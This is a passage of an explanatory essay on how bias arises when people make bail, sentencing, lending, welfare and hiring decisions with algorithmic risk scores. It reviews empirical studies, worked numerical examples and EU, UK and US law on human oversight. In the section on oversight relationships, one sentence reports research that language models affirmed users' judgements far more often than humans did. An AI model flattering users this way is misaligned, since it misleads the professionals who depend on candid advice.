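The main reply to this argument is that people who depart from a score may be predicting well but pursuing a goal other than accurate prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies Virginia, where judges began receiving risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score considerably. Yet judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants with high scores, in keeping with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for less blame. Someone who looks only at reoffending would count these sentences as prediction errors.

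The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12%, both relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, those increases would have been 15 points and 53%. Stevenson and Doleac found in the 2024 version of the study that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall, but it would also have overridden a principle that many people think sentencing should respect.

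Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier work, including the 2018 simulation, may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason. The objection applies less to Rambachan and Ludwig, who allowed for leniency by age and still found mistakes. Their test could be wrong about a judge who is lenient for reasons the records omit, such as family circumstances, if the defendants who benefit are also more likely to miss court. The objection is also weaker for bail than for sentencing. New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, and Arnold and colleagues found a similar racial disparity when they counted only missed court dates as misconduct.

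A legitimate aim can also produce bias if people apply it unevenly. Mercy for the young is defensible, but not if judges show it more readily to a white 20-year-old than to a Black one. Stevenson and Doleac found that in the Virginia courts where the scores had most influence, judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, though they did not report this comparison for young defendants specifically.

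## The case that bias arises from the interaction

People who think bias arises from the interaction argue that the decisions a person makes with a model's help can be more biased, or less biased, than those either would make alone. Testing the person and the model separately can therefore be misleading.

Bias could shrink when a judge combines a model's estimate with their own. If the model overstates a group's risk by 6 points and the judge alone would understate it by 4, averaging the two estimates gives a figure only 1 point too high.

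An increase is harder to explain. If judges averaged the model's estimate with their own, using the same weights for everyone, the combined bias would fall between the model's and theirs. For it to fall outside that range, judges must use the score in some other way, such as trusting it more for one group than another, or counting a fact again when the score already includes it.

### How a group-blind prediction can leave bias in place

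Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show mathematically that a model that ignores group membership can lead to less fair decisions than one that takes it into account, if the model's user has mistaken beliefs about the groups.

Their decision-maker estimates an outcome, such as a test score, for people who differ only in whether they belong to group 1 or group 0. In this example, the decision-maker believes that group 1 averages 60 and group 0 averages 50, a gap of 10. The true averages are 51 and 49, a gap of 2. The decision-maker's uncertainty about each group's average, measured as a variance, is 4. Individual scores vary around their group's average with a variance of 100. The model has 100 past cases, 50 from each group, but the decision-maker sees only its prediction for the person being assessed.

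Suppose the prediction is group-specific, meaning that it is the average of the 50 past cases from the person's own group. An average of 50 cases has a variance of 100/50 = 2. A rational decision-maker weights each source of information by the inverse of its variance, so the belief gets 1/4 and the prediction gets 1/2:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\frac{1}{4}\times\text{belief} + \frac{1}{2}\times\text{prediction}}{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{2}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{belief} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{prediction}$$

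On average over possible sets of past cases, the estimate is 54 for group 1 (60/3 + (2 × 51)/3) and 49.3 for group 0 (50/3 + (2 × 49)/3). The gap is therefore 4.7, one third of the believed gap of 10 plus two thirds of the true gap of 2.

Now suppose the prediction is group-blind. It is the average of all 100 cases, about 50, whichever group the person belongs to. The decision-maker had expected an overall average of 55 and revises it in the same proportions, to 55/3 + (2 × 50)/3 = 51.7. But the prediction carries no information about the gap, since true averages of 51 and 49 would produce an overall average of 50, and so would 55 and 45. The decision-maker lowers both estimates by 3.3 points, and the gap stays at 10. (It stays at exactly 10 because the groups are the same size and the decision-maker is equally unsure about each.)

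| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 51 | 49 | 2 |
| Human alone | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Group-blind model alone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Human assisted by group-blind model | 56.7 | 46.7 | 10 |
| Group-specific model alone | 51 | 49 | 2 |
| Human assisted by group-specific model | 54 | 49.3 | 4.7 |

An auditor who compared the two models without a human would prefer the group-blind one because it has no gap, but it leads to the larger gap in assisted decisions. It also makes those decisions less accurate. Excluding the unavoidable error from individual variation, their average squared error is about 19 with the group-blind prediction and 5 with the group-specific one. Without a human, the two predictions happen to be equally accurate in this example.

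With 1,000 past cases instead of 100, the assisted gap under the group-specific model falls to 2.4, but the gap under the group-blind prediction stays at 10 however much data there is. Gillis and colleagues prove that the same reversal occurs for a wide range of beliefs, provided there is enough data and the decision-maker is open to changing their mind.

Which model is better depends on who uses it. If a decision-maker wrongly believes that there is no gap between the groups, the group-blind prediction leaves that person's gap at 0, and the group-specific prediction raises it to 1.3. This is a larger disparity because Gillis and colleagues use conditional parity, under which a difference between the groups counts as a disparity even if it is accurate.

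The result also assumes that the decision-maker's bias comes from mistaken beliefs, not dislike, and that the past cases are themselves unbiased. If the past cases are biased, leaving out group membership could make the prediction more accurate.

### Guessing maths scores

Gillis and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,241 online participants. Each guessed how well up to twelve people had done on a six-question maths test, and earned more for accurate guesses. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar test-takers. In half of the conditions, the researchers calculated this average separately for men and women, and in the other half they pooled the sexes.

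Women had done slightly better than men. Participants who saw pooled averages, which were equal for men and women, guessed that men had done better. Those who saw separate averages, which favoured women, rated men and women about equally. As in the theory, the gender gap in people's guesses was larger when the averages showed no gap.

However, the researchers caution that this result seems to come from a misunderstanding about education rather than prejudice against women. Women in the sample were less likely to have a four-year degree, and participants failed to see that the link between education and maths scores differed by gender. The theory concerns people who differ only in their group. When the researchers compared men and women of similar age and education, participants with pooled averages rated them about equally. Separate averages led participants to rate the women higher, which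 was more accurate but widened the gap between similar people.

The researchers label these results preliminary. The results are evidence that changing a model's inputs can change the gap in human judgements, but they are not evidence that group-specific information corrects a false belief about otherwise similar people.

### How an unbiased prediction can enlarge human bias

In the worked example, the prediction at worst leaves the decision-maker's bias unchanged. But Khan (2023) describes a way a better prediction can increase bias, in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, a working paper from Queen's University in Canada.

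Khan imagines a bank whose model predicts each applicant's risk of default. The predictions contain random errors but do not favour minority or majority applicants, and the two groups have the same distribution of true risk. Out of dislike or a false belief, a loan officer adds 10 points to the prediction for every minority applicant, then refuses anyone whose figure is above 50%. The officer therefore refuses minority applicants whose predicted risk is above 40%.

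With perfect predictions, the officer would always refuse a minority applicant whose true risk is 45% and always accept a white applicant with the same risk. With noisy predictions, the minority applicant's predicted risk is sometimes low enough by chance to get the loan. Khan calls such people "saved by randomness". When the bank buys a more precise model, fewer of them get loans.

The table gives refusal rates for minority and white applicants, calculated from Khan's formulas. The size of the error is its standard deviation. The last row assumes that applicants' true risks follow a bell curve centred on 50%, one of the distributions Khan considers.

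| Applicants | Errors of 20 points | Errors of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of 30% | 31% against 16% | 2% against 0% |
| True risk of 45% | 60% against 40% | 84% against 16% |
| All applicants | 65% against 50% | 72% against 50% |

A more precise model harms minority applicants near the cutoff, but it protects those who are clearly safe, because the officer's 10 points no longer combine with a large model error to push them above the cutoff. In this example the harm outweighs the protection, so the overall gap grows from 15 to 22 points even though the officer is no more prejudiced than before. The overall effect depends on where applicants fall relative to the cutoff. If the bank refused anyone above 25%, the same improvement would shrink the gap from about 8 points to 5.

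Khan assumes that the officer keeps adding 10 points after the new model arrives. This is plausible for a while, since officers may not know how the model works or that it has improved, and they get little feedback on their decisions. Over a longer period they might adjust. The argument is also theoretical, with no data from actual lenders. Still, it suggests that a bank could easily look for bias in the wrong place. A manager who sees the racial gap widen just after installing a new model will probably suspect the model, but trying to remove bias from it will achieve nothing if the model is unbiased.

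### When people respond differently to the same score

Khan's officer treats every prediction for a minority applicant the same way, but real people may also give the score more weight in some cases than in others. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested this with 554 US participants recruited online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, including their race, and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested if released. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race.

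Both groups of participants judged defendants from the same pool of 500, so the researchers could measure how far the score moved people's estimates. If participants without the score estimated a defendant's risk at 40%, those with it estimated 46%, and the score was 50%, then the score had moved estimates 60% of the way toward it.

When the model's score was lower than people's unaided estimates, they moved their estimates about 60% of the way toward it for both Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, they moved 68% of the way for Black defendants but 54% for white defendants. Suppose people working alone would estimate 40% for both a Black and a white defendant, and the model gives both 50%. The assisted estimates would be 46.8% for the Black defendant and 45.4% for the white defendant, even though the model and the people working alone each treat the two alike.

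Participants were also more likely to choose a number above the score for Black defendants (30% of the time, compared with 22% for white defendants) and less likely to go below it (29% compared with 37%). Race itself did not explain these differences once the researchers accounted for other facts about the defendants. Participants went above the score for people with more arrests and convictions or an earlier missed court date, and Black defendants had more of these on average. But the model had already used those facts, so participants were counting them twice.

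Double counting can make assisted decisions more biased than those the model or the judge would make alone. In the earlier invented bail example, the model added 8 points for a prior conviction, which created an average gap of 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 points between Black and white defendants who posed the same risk. A judge working alone who also added 8 points would produce the same gap. If that judge instead starts from the model's score and adds 5 more points for the same conviction, the gap grows to 0.10 × 13 = 1.3 points.

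The effects in the experiment were small. When the score was higher than participants' unaided estimates, it raised their average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that was not statistically clear in the main analysis. The score also made participants more accurate. They wrongly rated 14.8% of compliant defendants as risky when they saw the score, compared with 17.7% when they did not and 10.1% for the model alone. For each race, the score closed about 39% of the gap between unaided participants and the model. So the uneven responses do not mean that Black defendants would have been better off without the scores.

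### When a score changes how people weigh risk

A judge setting bail has to estimate the defendant's risk and weigh it against the defendant's liberty. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how the judge weighs it. If a score also changes the weighing, that change is hard to attribute to the judge or the model alone, because the judge did not weigh risk that way before and the model only estimates risk.

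If participants detain more people after seeing a score, their decisions alone do not show whether they raised their estimates of risk or became less willing to accept it. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated these two explanations in an experiment with 2,140 online participants. About half judged defendants awaiting trial, and the others judged applications for government home-improvement loans.

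Asking people for a risk estimate just before a decision would draw their attention to risk. The researchers therefore had a quarter of participants estimate risks and the rest make decisions about the same people, with and without a score. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for the risk the decision-makers perceived. If the score affected only estimates, people who saw it should have been as likely to detain someone at a given level of perceived risk as people who did not.

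In the bail cases, the scores changed more than participants' estimates of risk. Participants who saw scores also responded more strongly to differences in perceived risk. Suppose that people without scores would detain 30% of defendants at one level of perceived risk and 50% at a higher level, while people with scores would detain 25% and 55%. A group with more members at the higher level would then fare worse, even if nobody paid attention to race. The researchers calculated that this change in weighing increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%, compared with a scenario in which the scores affected only people's estimates. How much of that increase was unwarranted depends on how much of the perceived difference in risk was real.

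In the loan cases, participants became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. The loan data did not include race, so this result is not evidence about racial disparity.

The participants in both experiments were laypeople assessing cases on a screen, and judges may have more settled views on how to balance risk against liberty. Green and Chen reply that judges show many of the same biases as laypeople, and that results from similar experiments have closely matched what researchers later saw in courts.

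### Bias that people learn from a model

The experiments described so far measure people's responses in a single short session. Someone who works with a model for months might also start to judge differently when not using it. Two groups of psychologists have tested whether people adopt a model's errors.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias from people to a model and back to other people. Fifty participants briefly saw sets of twelve faces and said whether each set looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

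The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If 53% of the answers in the training data are "sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones, a model will be right most often by always answering "sad". When the researchers trained a model on random answers with this small bias, it always answered "sad". A model trained on accurate answers with the same bias copied the bias without enlarging it.

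A new group of participants then judged sets of faces. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer for that set, rose from 50% before they interacted with the model to 61% by the last block of trials. Participants who instead saw other people's answers showed no such increase. When the researchers told participants that the model's answers came from a person, the share reached only 55%, so people's beliefs about AI contributed to the effect.

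Another of the experiments came closer than the one on sad faces to showing a disparity between groups of people. When asked for pictures of financial managers, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time. Participants had to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing any of the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change. Glickman and Sharot do not know how long such effects last.

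*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. Participants sorted images of fictional tissue samples into healthy and diseased, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave the right answer for every type of sample except one, with 40% dark cells and 60% light, which it always misclassified. People working alone misclassified these samples about 6% of the time, and people with the AI did so 35% of the time. After the researchers removed the AI, those who had used it still made the error 18% of the time, against 5% for those who never had. The people who had used the AI also tended to apply its mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had given no advice.

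In a further experiment, participants who used the AI first had an error rate of 37% with it and 33% afterwards without it. Doing the task alone first did not protect other participants, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% when they began using the AI, even though about four in five participants in the experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes.

All of this happened within one sitting, with students and online volunteers, so it is weak evidence about what an experienced clinician would do months later. The simulated AI also erred on one type of tissue sample, which would cause a disparity between patient groups only if such samples came more often from one group.

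Warning people in advance seems to help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made the error 13% of the time while using the AI, compared with 29% for those not told this. After the AI was removed, the rates were 7% and 19%, but that difference was not statistically clear. In a later experiment, people who received a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

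### The objection that this is human bias under another name

Some of these results begin with a person who is already biased. The decision-maker in the theory of Gillis and colleagues overestimates the gap between groups before seeing any prediction, and Khan's loan officer penalises every minority applicant. Without the false belief or the penalty, the excess disparity would disappear, whichever model they used. A critic could fairly call these cases of human bias, where the model affects only how much of the bias reaches the decision.

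That effect can still be large. The same person, with the same mistaken belief, produces a gap of 10 or 4.7 depending on what information the model uses. An employer who cannot quickly change managers' beliefs may be able to change the model. Khan accepts that the bias in the loan example is human, but argues that it matters whether a model creates bias or amplifies it. The bank should correct the model or its data if the model creates the bias, but might do better to give the officer less discretion if the model amplifies a bias the officer already had.

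The objection does not fit the results on learned bias, because people working alone rarely misclassified the tissue samples. Glickman and Sharot also ran a task in which people estimated how many of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. As a group, participants had no detectable bias until they worked with an algorithm whose estimates were consistently too high. The bias did start in the model, and an accurate algorithm improved people's estimates in the same task. However, if users have already learned a model's errors, replacing the model may not be enough to remove them, and the hospital might also have to retrain its staff.

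Green and Chen's 2019 results are harder to attribute to the person or the score alone. People responded more strongly to high scores when the defendant was Black. This looks like ordinary prejudice, since race itself helped to predict the response, but a test of the same people without a score could miss it. Double counting can happen without prejudice. A judge who gives a prior conviction a reasonable weight when working alone may add that same weight to a score that already includes the conviction. This is a human error, but a judge can make it only with a score. Telling the judge which facts the score already covers might be enough to prevent it, although Green and Chen did not test that remedy.

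## The argument that these systems should not decide alone

A court that cared only about unwarranted disparity would measure it with the judge alone, the model alone and the judge assisted by the model, then adopt whichever arrangement produced the least. If that were the model alone, the judge would have no role. Many people would object, for different reasons. Some expect a judge to catch the model's mistakes, so evidence that judges add bias would count heavily against their view. Others think a person should decide, or at least be available, even if the outcomes are no fairer.

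### A person knows things the model does not

Kentucky's checklist adds 2 points for a missed court date, whether the defendant ran away or was in hospital that day. A judge can ask which it was. Someone deciding a welfare claim or a job application can also learn facts that the model has no input for.

If this argument is right, we can expect more accurate decisions, but we can expect less bias only if people use what they learn evenly across groups. Suppose a model alone would wrongly jail 10 of every 100 defendants in group 1 and 20 of every 100 in group 2, always because they missed a court date for an innocent reason. A judge who believes every explanation from group 1 but only half of those from group 2 would cut the wrongful jailings to 0 in group 1 and 10 in group 2. That prevents 20 mistakes, but the gap between the groups is still 10 points.

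In *Humans Out of the Loop*, a talk given in February, Himmelreich (2026) argues against the usual call for human oversight. People mistake difficult cases for easy ones, Himmelreich argues, so they ignore a model's advice just when it would help them most. Himmelreich concludes that decision-makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the model, as Odysseus had himself bound to the mast. The findings of Hoffman and colleagues are at least consistent with this conclusion, since managers who more often overrode a hiring test made worse hires.

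The argument from private knowledge gives no reason to let people override a model if their overrides make decisions worse. Only records of real overrides can show whether they do in a given court or firm. Even when people know something useful, they don't need the final say, because a clerk could record why a defendant missed court and the model could take that into account.

### Each case deserves individual judgement

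In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns defends individual justice as a different reason for keeping a person involved. Binns uses the term to mean assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A model can't do this because it works by generalising from other cases. The score of the Kentucky defendant with 13 points reflects how earlier people with similar records behaved. With more inputs, the model would compare him with people who resemble him more closely, but it would still be generalising from other people.

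This argument does not imply that human decisions will be less biased. Individual justice can conflict with consistency, since two conscientious judges may weigh the same facts differently. Evidence that human decisions are more unequal overall would therefore not refute the argument, as long as the judges actually consider each case.

That condition is hard to meet. Arnold and colleagues estimated that New York's bail judges relied partly on the average risk of a defendant's racial group. A judge who does this is also generalising, probably from fewer cases than a model would use. In Kentucky, a judge who decides within minutes over the telephone may give defendants little individual attention.

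The argument seems strongest where a decision passes judgement on a person, as sentencing does. Virginia's judges could not have learned from a forecast of reoffending how much blame a young defendant deserved. The argument is weaker for a small loan, since most applicants presumably care more about getting the right answer than about who considered their application.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

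If a welfare office wrongly stops a family's payments, the family can demand that an official give reasons, accept blame and put things right, but it can't demand any of this from a model. The argument holds however biased the official is, because people also need someone to answer for the bias.

This argument does not require an official to review every case. A legislature is accountable for a fixed scale of parking fines that allows no discretion. An agency's director could likewise be accountable for a model whose outputs are binding, but would need the power to change or withdraw it.

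Adding a reviewer can separate responsibility for a decision from power over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but its light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it.

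A caseworker who has five minutes per file and no explanation of the score is in a similar position. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) disputes the assumption, common in current US policy, that human review of the output is enough to preserve accountability. In the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, for example, doctors had a say in who enrolled, but they had not chosen cost as the model's label, so blaming them for the racial gap would not have fixed its main cause.

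### The affected person must be able to contest it

To contest a decision effectively, a person has to know that a model influenced it, learn the reasons, and reach someone with the power to reverse it. The right to contest is compatible with a model making the first decision alone, because human review can come afterwards. For example, a bank could let a model refuse loans and have staff reconsider any refusal that an applicant disputes.

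Being heard arguably matters even to people who lose, so this argument would hold even if human reviewers were shown to add bias. Whether appeals reduce bias depends on who appeals and who wins. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups. In group 1, 40 of them appeal. In group 2, where fewer people have the time or legal help, 20 do. If half of the appeals in each group succeed, 80 wrong refusals remain in group 1 and 90 in group 2, a disparity introduced by the appeals.

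Appeals also miss some kinds of bias. Nobody appeals against a decision in their own favour, yet the clearest fault in the New York bail model was its leniency toward risky white defendants. A woman rejected by a hiring model can point out an error in her file, but she can't see that the model would have advanced a man with the same record. Detecting that bias takes data on many decisions, which the employer has.

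### Where the law draws the line

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a rule that systems should not decide alone. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

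Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee click "refuse" whenever a score is low. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. An applicant rejected by a lender had asked SCHUFA how it calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA would escape the rule, and the lender would generally be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

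According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The judgment therefore gives automation bias a legal consequence. If staff nearly always follow a score, the law may treat what looks like an assisted decision as one made by the model alone. The judgment sets no threshold for how often staff must depart from the score to avoid this.

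In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then found that a compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but talks on a final law could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own. The existing Article 22 remains in force.

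The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, are not retroactive. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, but they must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as calling the new approach "a right of challenge with safeguards". British law now relies more on letting affected people contest decisions and less on having a person make them.

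The EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision. It classes many systems for hiring, credit, welfare and courts as high-risk, and Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These duties were due to apply to most such systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

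Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a private employer could keep using an old hiring tool outside these rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The same regulation recognises that the organisations using a system can also cause bias, and it allows them to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct it. An employer without data on ethnicity would struggle to tell whether its recruiters override recommendations more often for one ethnic group.

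The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that rated him high risk. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individualised sentence. The court ruled against him, holding that judges may consider such scores as long as the scores do not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required judges to receive written warnings, including that some studies had questioned whether these tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.

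The judge's freedom to disregard the score was central to the court's reasoning. But a judge may not know how much a score influenced a sentence, so any limit on that influence is hard to enforce. The ruling also left Loomis little to contest, because he never learned how COMPAS weighed his answers.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

All of these rules must distinguish someone who makes a decision from someone who merely signs it. Under European regulators' guidance on Article 22, the person should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. British law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that, for employers, this means someone must be actively and genuinely involved, able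 to influence the decision before it takes effect, and authorised to change the outcome.

Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that the system enable its overseers to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. The Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

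The ICO examined automated recruitment at more than 30 employers and found that the employers often relied solely on the tools without effective oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also noted that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

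Even full compliance with a requirement for meaningful human involvement would not guarantee fair decisions. A recruiter with time, training and complete authority clearly meets that requirement, but may still be the only source of a disparity.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes a stricter standard. An overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A recruiter who knowingly disfavours women would fail the last condition. A recruiter who does so out of habit, without realising it, might seem to meet all four, and the employer would discover the problem only by comparing overrides for men and women.

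### The argument that oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict solely automated decisions, while others require human discretion or "meaningful" human input. Meaningful input usually means that the person can override the tool, understands it, and does not rely on it too heavily.

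Green's first objection, that people cannot do what these policies ask of them, depends on how often reviewers miss errors. The second is that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. A court might hesitate to let an unreliable score set sentences but accept it once a judge has the last word, even though the judge may be unable to tell when the score is wrong. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can both blame the judge. *Loomis* fits this pattern, because the court answered doubts about the tool by relying on the judge's discretion.

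The objection is weaker where people who are mediocre at overseeing a flawed tool still make better decisions with it than without it, as they did with the score in Green and Chen's own 2019 experiment.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how little protection a human decision may offer when a model has chosen the cases. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. For several years, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why an application had scored high. In the wider affair, the authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The government resigned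 over it in January 2021.

Checking files by hand may not correct bias in how a model selects them. Suppose 100 families in each of two groups have made the same small mistake on their forms, and the model selects 60 from group 1 and 20 from group 2. Officials who apply the rules identically to every file will demand money from three times as many families in group 1. They never see the files the model didn't select, so they can't discover the gap from the cases they review, however carefully they work.

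The model was only one source of the harm. The tax administration often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a minor error, and the courts upheld this for years. Officials also investigated parents because of the childcare agency they used. A better model would have changed which families officials scrutinized, but the rules would have treated those families just as harshly.

### Seeming fair and being fair

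Human review may reassure the public whether or not it improves decisions. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The researchers randomly assigned participants to these versions and varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

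People generally see a machine's decision as less fair than a human judge's. Giving a human the final say eliminated this gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the machine's recommendation. Chen and colleagues warn that this creates a risk of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process seem legitimate.

The experiments measured how fair a procedure seemed to observers, not whether its decisions treated groups equally. A judge who doubled a racial disparity could have earned the same ratings as one who removed it. Perceived fairness has some value of its own, since people may be more willing to accept a ruling they think is fair. But it gives agencies little incentive to pay for careful review if a cursory one reassures people just as well.

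Human review reassured some groups more than others. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. High average approval could therefore hide doubts among people with particular reason to worry about racial disparities.

### Requiring proof that oversight works

Green would shift the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

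For bail, this could mean giving judges realistic cases with deliberate errors in the scores and checking whether they catch errors against Black defendants as often as errors against white defendants. If they don't, the court could not cite their discretion as a safeguard against racial bias. The same trial could include judges who don't see the scores, to show whether the tool improves on existing practice.

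The proposal has weaknesses. Judges who know they are in a trial may take more care than on a busy day, and a test before adoption cannot show how they will behave after two years with the tool. A democratic majority might also approve a system that mainly harms a minority. If only new tools need proof, an agency could keep a biased human process because nobody has to justify it. Mullainathan made a similar complaint about Amazon's return to its recruiters.

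*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on one person's relationship with a machine. These include relationships among professionals, between professionals and developers, and between professionals and the people their decisions affect. A confident-looking score may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague for advice. Chatbots may add to the problem by agreeing too readily. Banks cites research in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. Professionals also need contact with developers so they can help curate the data and monitor the model.

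On this view, Dutch officials would have needed a way to ask the model's developers why certain families kept appearing, and to discuss cases with one another. That might have exposed the use of nationality. But colleagues who share a prejudice can reinforce it in one another, and Banks offers a theory of oversight without measuring its effect on disparities. An agency could measure this effect by introducing regular case discussions in some offices but not others, then comparing how the two sets of offices treat similar applicants from different groups.

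## How to tell which part produced a disparity

An agency that wants to reduce a disparity needs to know how much correcting the model would reduce it, and how much correcting the way people use the model would. The agency can calculate this if it knows every relevant rate, but there is more than one right answer, because correcting one part changes how much the other contributes to the disparity.

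### Dividing up a 15-point gap

Suppose a lender's model recommends approval for 60% of applicants in group A and 50% of equally qualified applicants in group B. Loan officers accept 95% of the recommended approvals for A and 90% for B. They also turn 20% of A's recommended rejections into approvals, and 10% of B's. For every 100 applicants in each group, the lender approves:

- Group A: 60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.20 = 57 + 8 = 65
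- Group B: 50 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.10 = 45 + 5 = 50

The gap is 15 points, all of it unwarranted because the applicants are equally qualified.

If the lender first corrects the model, so that it recommends approval for 60% of both groups, B's approval rate rises to 58% (60 × 0.90 + 40 × 0.10), which removes 8 points of the gap. If the lender instead first gets officers to treat recommendations for B as they treat those for A, B's rate rises to 57.5% (50 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.20), which removes 7.5 points. In either case, making the other correction as well removes the rest of the gap.

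| Corrected first | Points removed by correcting the model | Points removed by correcting the overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 7 |
| Overrides | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The shares depend on the order because a recommendation matters only as much as officers let it. Let *r* be the share of a group that the model recommends for approval, *a* the share of those approvals that officers accept, and *f* the share of rejections that they overturn. Then

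$$\text{approval rate} = ra + (1-r)f = f + r(a-f)$$

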